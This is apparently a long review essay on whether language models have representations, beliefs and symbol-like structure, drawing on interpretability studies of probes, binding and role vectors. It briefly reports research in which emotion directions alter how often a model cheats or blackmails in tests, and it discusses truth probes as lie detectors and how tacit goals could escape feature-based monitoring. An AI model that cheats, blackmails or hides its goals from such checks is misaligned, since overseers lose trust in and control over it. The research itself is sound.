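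A component can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. The ancient Romans made concrete that lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Similarly, a direction in a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about capitals even if no engineer has noticed it, and it misrepresents when it carries the wrong information.

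On this account, the accidental copy has content as soon as someone uses it to answer questions, and in the Kraków case both models make a mistake if people rely on them for facts. The paper argues that this suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know how a component contributes to what people use a model for now, or how it might fail. That seems right, because an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer gains nothing from learning that the faulty component has no content because of an accident in its past.

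The account is weaker as an answer to Bender and Koller. They asked whether a model's states could mean anything apart from what people bring to them, and on this account the states' content depends on people's purposes. That content could also change when the purposes do. If someone uses the chatbot to answer questions in the morning and to write fantasy novels in the afternoon, the same direction might have the function of tracking Poland's capital only in the morning.

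Letting users fix content also implies that someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon has a very inaccurate map of Brussels. That would be a strange thing to say, since the person is misusing a map of Lisbon. Ruyant, who gives this example in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that norms of appropriate use, rather than each user's intentions, determine what a model represents. A defender of deployment functions could likewise count only established uses.

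Ruyant applies this to the language model as a whole, not to its internal states, and concludes that the model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. On this view, a chatbot's reply is a made-up example of such a text, and talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction. Some of the model's internal states could still represent cities, just as a novelist's notes can contain an accurate street plan.

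The dispute so far rests on the assumption that if a state represents something, people have a word for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents may be partly or wholly alien, because models' histories and standards of success are so different from people's. The Othello network, which tracked "mine" and "yours" when researchers were looking for black and white, is a mild example, because people could easily state the content once they had found it. A state that tracks something useful for predicting text might have no short description in any human language, in which case even a carefully chosen label would be wrong.

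### Probes for truth

The label "truth" is harder to verify than "dog" or "capital" because many other properties correlate with truth. Researchers train truth probes on statements known to be true or false. If such a probe detected what the model represents as true, they could use it to check whether the model was lying.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes sometimes scored below chance on negated statements. A probe could do this if it had learned to detect whether a sentence puts together words that belong together, such as "Paris" and "France". It would be right about "Paris is in France" but wrong about "Paris is not in France", and if it ignored "not" completely, it would get every negated statement wrong. Adding negated statements to the training data might fix this failure, but the new probe could still be relying on some other property that correlates with truth in the enlarged set.

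Levinstein and Herrmann also examined contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need anyone to say which statements are true. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces the loss

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

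Truth meets these requirements, but so do many other properties. For example, many people wrongly believe that astronauts on the moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. On the question of whether they can, a probe for truth might give "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9, while a probe for what many people believe might give "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Both have a loss of (1 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.01, so the method doesn't favor the probe for truth.

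Labelled examples of popular myths would distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what most people believe. A probe for what well-informed people believe is much harder to distinguish from a truth probe, because well-informed people write the labels. The two probes would match on every statement that researchers knew how to label. Researchers could do better with statements that nobody could settle when the model was trained but that later evidence decided. But the model would often have no way to work out the answers, so even a perfect truth probe might do badly.

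Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have no beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), their later paper, argues that tracking truth is useful for so many tasks that models may well do it, just as they seem to represent directions and colours. They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state is usually right about subjects where we would expect the model to be.
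- **Coherence:** the model's apparent beliefs fit together logically.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

The failure on negations violates two of these. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 and "Paris is not in France" 0.9, the two add up to 1.85 instead of 1, which is incoherent. The probe also stops working when the form of the sentence changes, so it isn't uniform. A probe trained by contrast-consistent search should give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, but that is weak evidence for coherence because it was trained to do so. A better test would use a relation not used in training, such as whether the probe avoids giving "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" a higher probability than "Rome is in Italy".

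To test whether a model uses an activation as a belief, a researcher could tell it that a shop closes on Sundays, shift the activation for that statement in the "false" direction, and ask the model to plan a Sunday errand. If the model plans to go to the shop, it may be using the activation as a belief. If it only becomes more likely to label the statement false, the direction might just control the words "true" and "false".

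By 2026, Levinstein was willing to claim much more than before about representation in language models, but not about belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against five conditions taken from philosophical theories of representation: internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They find quite strong evidence that models meet all five. They think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for these, much of it from how models behave in games, is inconclusive.

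A truth probe that generalises well could show that a model distinguishes true statements from false ones on the subjects tested, but it would leave the question of belief open. A working lie detector would also have to pick up what the model takes to be true, even when the researchers disagree with the model or don't know the answer.

### A direction called "desperate"

The same problem is worse with emotion words, because readers can easily take an emotion label to mean that the model has that emotion. In their 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic named directions after emotions, such as "desperate" and "calm". They found that these directions track which emotion is relevant at each point in a text, and that changing them affects how often the model cheats on tasks or uses blackmail in test scenarios.

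The label "desperate" on a direction could mean at least four things. The direction might track the word "desperate" and words that tend to appear with it. It might represent that someone in the text is desperate, or it might make the model write as a desperate person would. It might also be the model's own desperation.

Decoding supports only the weaker readings. Barenholtz showed that averaged word vectors can also identify which emotion a character feels, and nobody thinks word vectors are desperate. The interventions rule out the idea that the direction only records vocabulary. If strengthening it makes the model more likely to cheat, later layers use it to select actions in a way that fits the concept of desperation. But a model that had learned how desperate people behave, and was writing a desperate character, would respond in the same way.

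Sofroniew and colleagues call the directions representations of emotion concepts. They also say that the model has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and add that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Their experiments support that description. Someone who shortens it to "the model gets desperate" is claiming that the directions represent a state of the model rather than a concept.

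An experiment could distinguish some of the remaining readings. Suppose a frantic user asks a calm assistant for help with a flooded kitchen. If the direction is active while the model processes the user's message and inactive while it writes the reply, it is tracking whoever is desperate at that point. If it is active only when the assistant is about to act desperately, "the assistant's desperation" is a better label. Even then, the experiment would not show whether anything in the model feels what the assistant expresses, because the assistant is a character that the model writes.

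## Do the patterns behave like symbols?

Labeling every latent in a sparse autoencoder produces something like a dictionary. In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that much of the field had come to assume, often without admitting it, that such a dictionary could describe the whole network. Smith called the underlying view the strong feature hypothesis and saw an obvious parallel with the language of thought.

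### A complete catalogue

The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a network computes only with directions in activation space, which Smith calls atoms. The second is that every atom has one fixed meaning, which people can understand by studying that atom alone. If both are true, a long enough list of atoms and their meanings would describe the entire computation. The claims are independent, since a network could compute only with atoms even if many of them made no sense to people.

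Some plans for making AI safe need both. Elhage and colleagues' study of superposition and a later essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested listing all of a model's features and checking whether each was safe. After Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, its researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. Smith thought researchers could easily rely on the hypothesis without openly defending it, and that plans and methods that assumed it were surprisingly common. But Smith didn't think it had to be true for sparse autoencoders to be useful.

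It is hard to say what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of all the breeds, and nobody can say whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". An autoencoder with enough latents can keep drawing finer distinctions until it has one latent for every input. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, such as "the Whale", and so misses the point of having a number system.

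A latent's meaning can also depend on its role in a circuit. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. These latents fired most strongly on passages that suggested much narrower meanings, so a label based on those passages would have missed what the latents did in the circuit.

Some variables don't correspond to anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions, but the count isn't a property of the program's input or output. Smith sees no reason why a network shouldn't have variables like this. A researcher who looked only at the text that activates them would struggle to work out what they were for.

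The last argument is that the explanation leads to a regress: if a model understands Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, something must explain how the feature understands Arabic. Smith later called this objection "likely always fatal" to versions of the hypothesis in which each atom has its own meaning. It works against anyone who thinks that finding the feature explains the understanding. An Arabic latent might respond only to the letters of the alphabet or also to grammar, and its label doesn't show which. The regress has less force against Fodor's symbols, which don't have to understand anything because the rules operate only on their form.

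### Tacit representation

Smith also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". A spreadsheet cell that contains a price represents it explicitly, because one part of the system stands for the price. Dennett thought a system can also represent something tacitly, by being disposed to behave in the right way, even if no part of the system stands for that thing.

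A chess player could represent the rule for moving a knight explicitly and look it up. But the player then has to apply the rule, and if applying a rule always required looking up another, the player would never move. So the player must be able to apply some rules without looking up others.

Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. The program then knows, in some sense, that A is better. The choice must appear somewhere inside the program, but there may be no internal state that stands for the reason, because the reason depends on the whole search. If so, a complete list of the network's features would leave the reason out.

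The same could be true of goals. Bacteria behave in many ways that together help them spread their genes, though no part of a bacterium represents that aim. If a language model pursued a goal like this, a search for a "goal" or "deception" feature could find nothing. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the chess example shows only that tacit representation is possible. That possibility undermines a safety guarantee based on a complete catalogue, but researchers can still use latents to find particular things that a model represents explicitly.

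Readers' replies were mostly about how to test the hypothesis. One pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish a network without atoms from a network whose atoms people can't interpret. Smith answered that it would count against the hypothesis if a structure clearly did a job in the network but didn't fit the atomic picture, and mentioned Engels and colleagues' circles of weekdays. Another reader asked whether the nonlinear layers in every transformer were already a counterexample. Smith said researchers had come to treat those layers as roughly manipulating directions, with everything else as noise, and should have been more suspicious of this.

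The essay's title said only that the hypothesis could be wrong. Smith later wrote that the title should have said it is wrong, and that the field had since moved away from the hypothesis. A version that keeps the atoms without any claims about their meanings seemed more defensible to Smith, though still doubtful.

Even if the strong feature hypothesis were true, a network would have only a vocabulary of features, and Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted a grammar for combining them. The features for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand could all be active whether Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand or the other way round, so the network also needs a way to represent who lives where.

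Language models can clearly tell such cases apart, but their behaviour doesn't show how. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now do many of the things that once seemed to require symbols. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. They conclude that such abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in human minds either. Symbols may describe the problem that people and networks both solve, but researchers have to look inside a network to see whether it uses symbols to solve it.

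### How models keep track of who lives where

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the activation. For a country a in pair k,

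activation = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. People's names have tags of their own in the same way.

Suppose the first two numbers in an activation identify the country and the third is the tag. France in the first pair is (1, 0, 0) and Thailand in the second is (0, 1, 1). Swapping the tags gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so a model that matches tags should now output that Bob lives in Paris. If a researcher also swaps the tags on Alice and Bob, the two changes should cancel out.

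Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second tags, and made these swaps in a version of Llama with 30 billion parameters. They scored the answers against the original passage.

| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person (%) | Correct about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
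| Both | 97 | 99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave each person the other's city. If the edits had made its answers random, it would have scored about 50%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also stay largely the same across contexts. In a version with three people, where chance accuracy is 33%, tags taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and Llama model they tested, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

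But unlike classical symbols, the tags aren't discrete. They are more like positions on a continuous scale. When the researchers replaced them with points between or beyond the original tags, the new tags usually worked too, as long as the two were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model confused the pairs.

The tags may also be less abstract than they first seemed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which people and things appear in the text, and that affects how the model binds them. Feng and Steinhardt had moved activations to different positions in the text with little effect, so a tag doesn't simply encode an activation's current position. It could still encode the original order of the pairs, for example that its pair came second.

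Order turns out to be only part of the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. They ran the model on a second list in which Ann came second and loved pie, with a question about Ann. They then copied the activation at the last word of this second prompt into the first run. The model's answer depends on what the copied activation carries:

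- If it carries the position "second", the answer is jam.
- If it carries "Ann", the answer is ale, because Ann loves ale in the original list.
- If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the answer is pie.

The models used all three signals. When a small Gemma model was given lists of twenty groups, each with three linked items, position largely determined its answers for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The models compensated with the other two signals, each of which picks out a single item precisely. A combination of all three predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. So these models bind names to things with several overlapping signals, some more precise than others, and no single signal does everything a symbol would.

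### Variables for abstract rules

A tag links two particular things, but a classical rule contains variables and applies to whatever fills them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables in Llama 3 70B. They showed the model two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary words, then the first two words of a third example. In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

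They proposed that three groups of attention heads do this in turn:

1. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the marks in the finished examples to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
3. Heads in later layers find the word that has that role in the unfinished example and output it.

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples like "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they patched the early heads' output for the last word from one example into the other, the model shifted towards the other rule's answer. The word was the same in both, so the output must have carried its role. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the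 right answer to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all of them were off.

This is closer to a classical process than binding is, because the model first predicts a role and then looks up the word, much as a program looks up the value of a variable. But the first two groups of heads also carried some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the process as an approximation of symbol processing. They suggest this could help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

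Good performance on the task isn't enough to show that a network has such variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task. They changed the role in the activation for an example's last word from A to B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule required (the flip rate).

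In one set of networks, any word could play either role during training, and the flip rate was 98%. In another, half the words were always As and the rest always Bs. These networks also answered almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to zero. They had apparently learned which words went with which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks trained this way on 100 words could no longer do the task, but those trained on a much larger vocabulary still could.

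Adding more rules or words also raised the flip rate. When the networks first became accurate, the rate was 5% with 100 words and two rules, 95% with ten rules, and close to 100% with two rules and at least 500 words. The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs.

These results partly support Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that networks permit systematic thought but don't guarantee it. The same architecture learned a rule from one set of data and a shortcut from another, so the architecture alone doesn't explain systematicity. An engineer can still produce systematicity by varying the training data.

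Li and Webb also reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama. Their small transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations until the output layer could read the right word. So two networks can behave as if they follow a rule over variables while using different internal mechanisms.

### Words and their roles

The most ambitious evidence concerns whole sentences. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that nobody designed to use tensor products use them anyway. Their method gives each word (the filler) and each grammatical position (the role) a vector, combines them with Smolensky's formula and adjusts the result with a linear transformation:

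h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

They fit these vectors, along with W and b, so that the formula approximated the network's activation h. Then they replaced h with the formula's result and checked whether the network still behaved the same way. It largely did in seven language models. The researchers studied one of these, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

The researchers also edited the activation a model produces for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", in which "clever" fills the role of describing the subject. When they moved "clever" to the role of describing the object, the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

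McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the network has a separate feature for every word in every role, such as "scientist-as-subject". They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The formula still predicted the activations for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If "scientist-as-subject" were an isolated feature, the fitted sentences would have provided no information about it. The result shows that the network builds its activations for different combinations in a consistent way. It doesn't show that the network can handle combinations that weren't in its training data, because that data presumably included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

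Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on a simpler case, sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the activations of three models designed to produce sentence embeddings, but for three ordinary language models they report only that it accounted for more than 60%. Probes they built directly from the formula were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. These probes use the same word vectors for subject and object, so their accuracy is good evidence that a word keeps its identity when it changes roles.

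The evidence for discreteness is weaker. The formula assumes discreteness by treating each word as either present in a role or absent from it. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this may be why autoencoders built from the formula generally reconstruct activations less well than trained ones, which can give each feature any strength. They also chose the roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern without nested clauses.

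Fodor's objection to tensor products applies here too, because the sum doesn't contain the pattern for "scientist" as a separate part. But McCoy and colleagues' edits show that the network's behaviour depends on which word fills which role, and this dependence is the part of the classical account that matters most for predicting what the network will do.

### Features and holism

If a network had a fixed set of features, that might seem to settle an old dispute about meaning. Holists think an expression's meaning comes from its relations to many or all of the other expressions in the language. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words in a space where those with similar meanings are close together. But sparse autoencoders suggest that "king" gets its meaning from separate features such as masculine, royal and leader.

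Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that the holistic picture of meaning survives the discovery of these features, as long as the features are countable. Grindrod takes this picture to be built into language models, but it might not be the correct theory of meaning for human language.

Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that holists have no good account of similar meanings, because two words can be close together in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod and colleagues answered that two spaces represent the meaning of "king" in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if its location differs and the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

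Separable features are consistent with this. Describing a house's position as a distance north and a distance east doesn't change which houses are near it. The features may also depend on one another, as when an algebra latent stops a mathematics latent from activating. This dependence may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model, but it is a reason not to treat latents as independent units of meaning.

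Holism is also compatible with classical symbols, since a symbol with a fixed form could still get its meaning from its relations to all the others.

### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers distinguishes finding which concepts are active in a system from finding what it represents as true, false or desirable. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might represent an instruction to kill people or an instruction not to. Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show the system's attitude toward it, because a system might believe that some group of people is unsuccessful or have that as a goal.

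Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger" that records a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence as they occur. In a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen will win, then the goal of making that move.

Sparse autoencoders could supply a log of concepts, but Chalmers thinks there can't be a separate latent for every proposition. Even Zhang and McCoy's single sentence pattern, with 77 occupations and five verbs, produces more than 29,000 sentences, and a longer pattern would produce many more. A network therefore needs some way to build propositions out of concepts.

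Binding may connect patterns for individual concepts to whole propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to determine which names the model has bound to which countries. From a passage about several people, the method can produce a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". So far it works only where researchers have specified the types of things and relations in advance, and it doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals.

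Editing a single fact gives a less encouraging result. Researchers changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when they gave it the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes such failures as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. A Mentalese sentence about the tower and Rome should be available to processes that start from either the tower or the city.

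On Chalmers's account, a system can represent propositions without a language of thought. He includes a mouse's mental map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence. Finding out what a model represents as true would therefore not show whether it uses symbols to do so.

### Which symbol-like properties researchers have found

| Pattern | Discrete? | Same across contexts? | Combines by syntax? |
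|---|---|---|---|
| Binding tags (Feng and Steinhardt) | No, because intermediate values also work | Largely, though less well on dissimilar tasks | Links members of a pair, which is much less than syntax |
| Roles in abstract rules (Yang and colleagues) | Not established | Mostly, with traces of particular words | Yes, for two simple rules |
| Words in grammatical roles (McCoy and colleagues) | Assumed by the method | Yes, for the words and roles tested | Yes in part, but the sum doesn't contain its parts |

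Stable identity is the best-supported property. Tags taken from one task work in others, and a word's vector stays recognisably the same whether the word is a subject or an object. There is also good causal evidence that models combine things according to their roles, though it comes mostly from short, carefully controlled inputs. Discreteness has the least support, and for binding tags the evidence is against it.

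Nobody has shown that a language model has the full set of properties in one mechanism, or that a catalogue of its features would be complete. Length is a particular problem because a classical rule works on expressions of any length, whereas the positional signal in the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied became unreliable as the list grew. People also lose track of long lists and deeply nested sentences, which defenders of the language of thought usually attribute to limited memory. The same explanation might apply to networks, but someone would have to show that a network applies one rule at every length and that only its memory fails.
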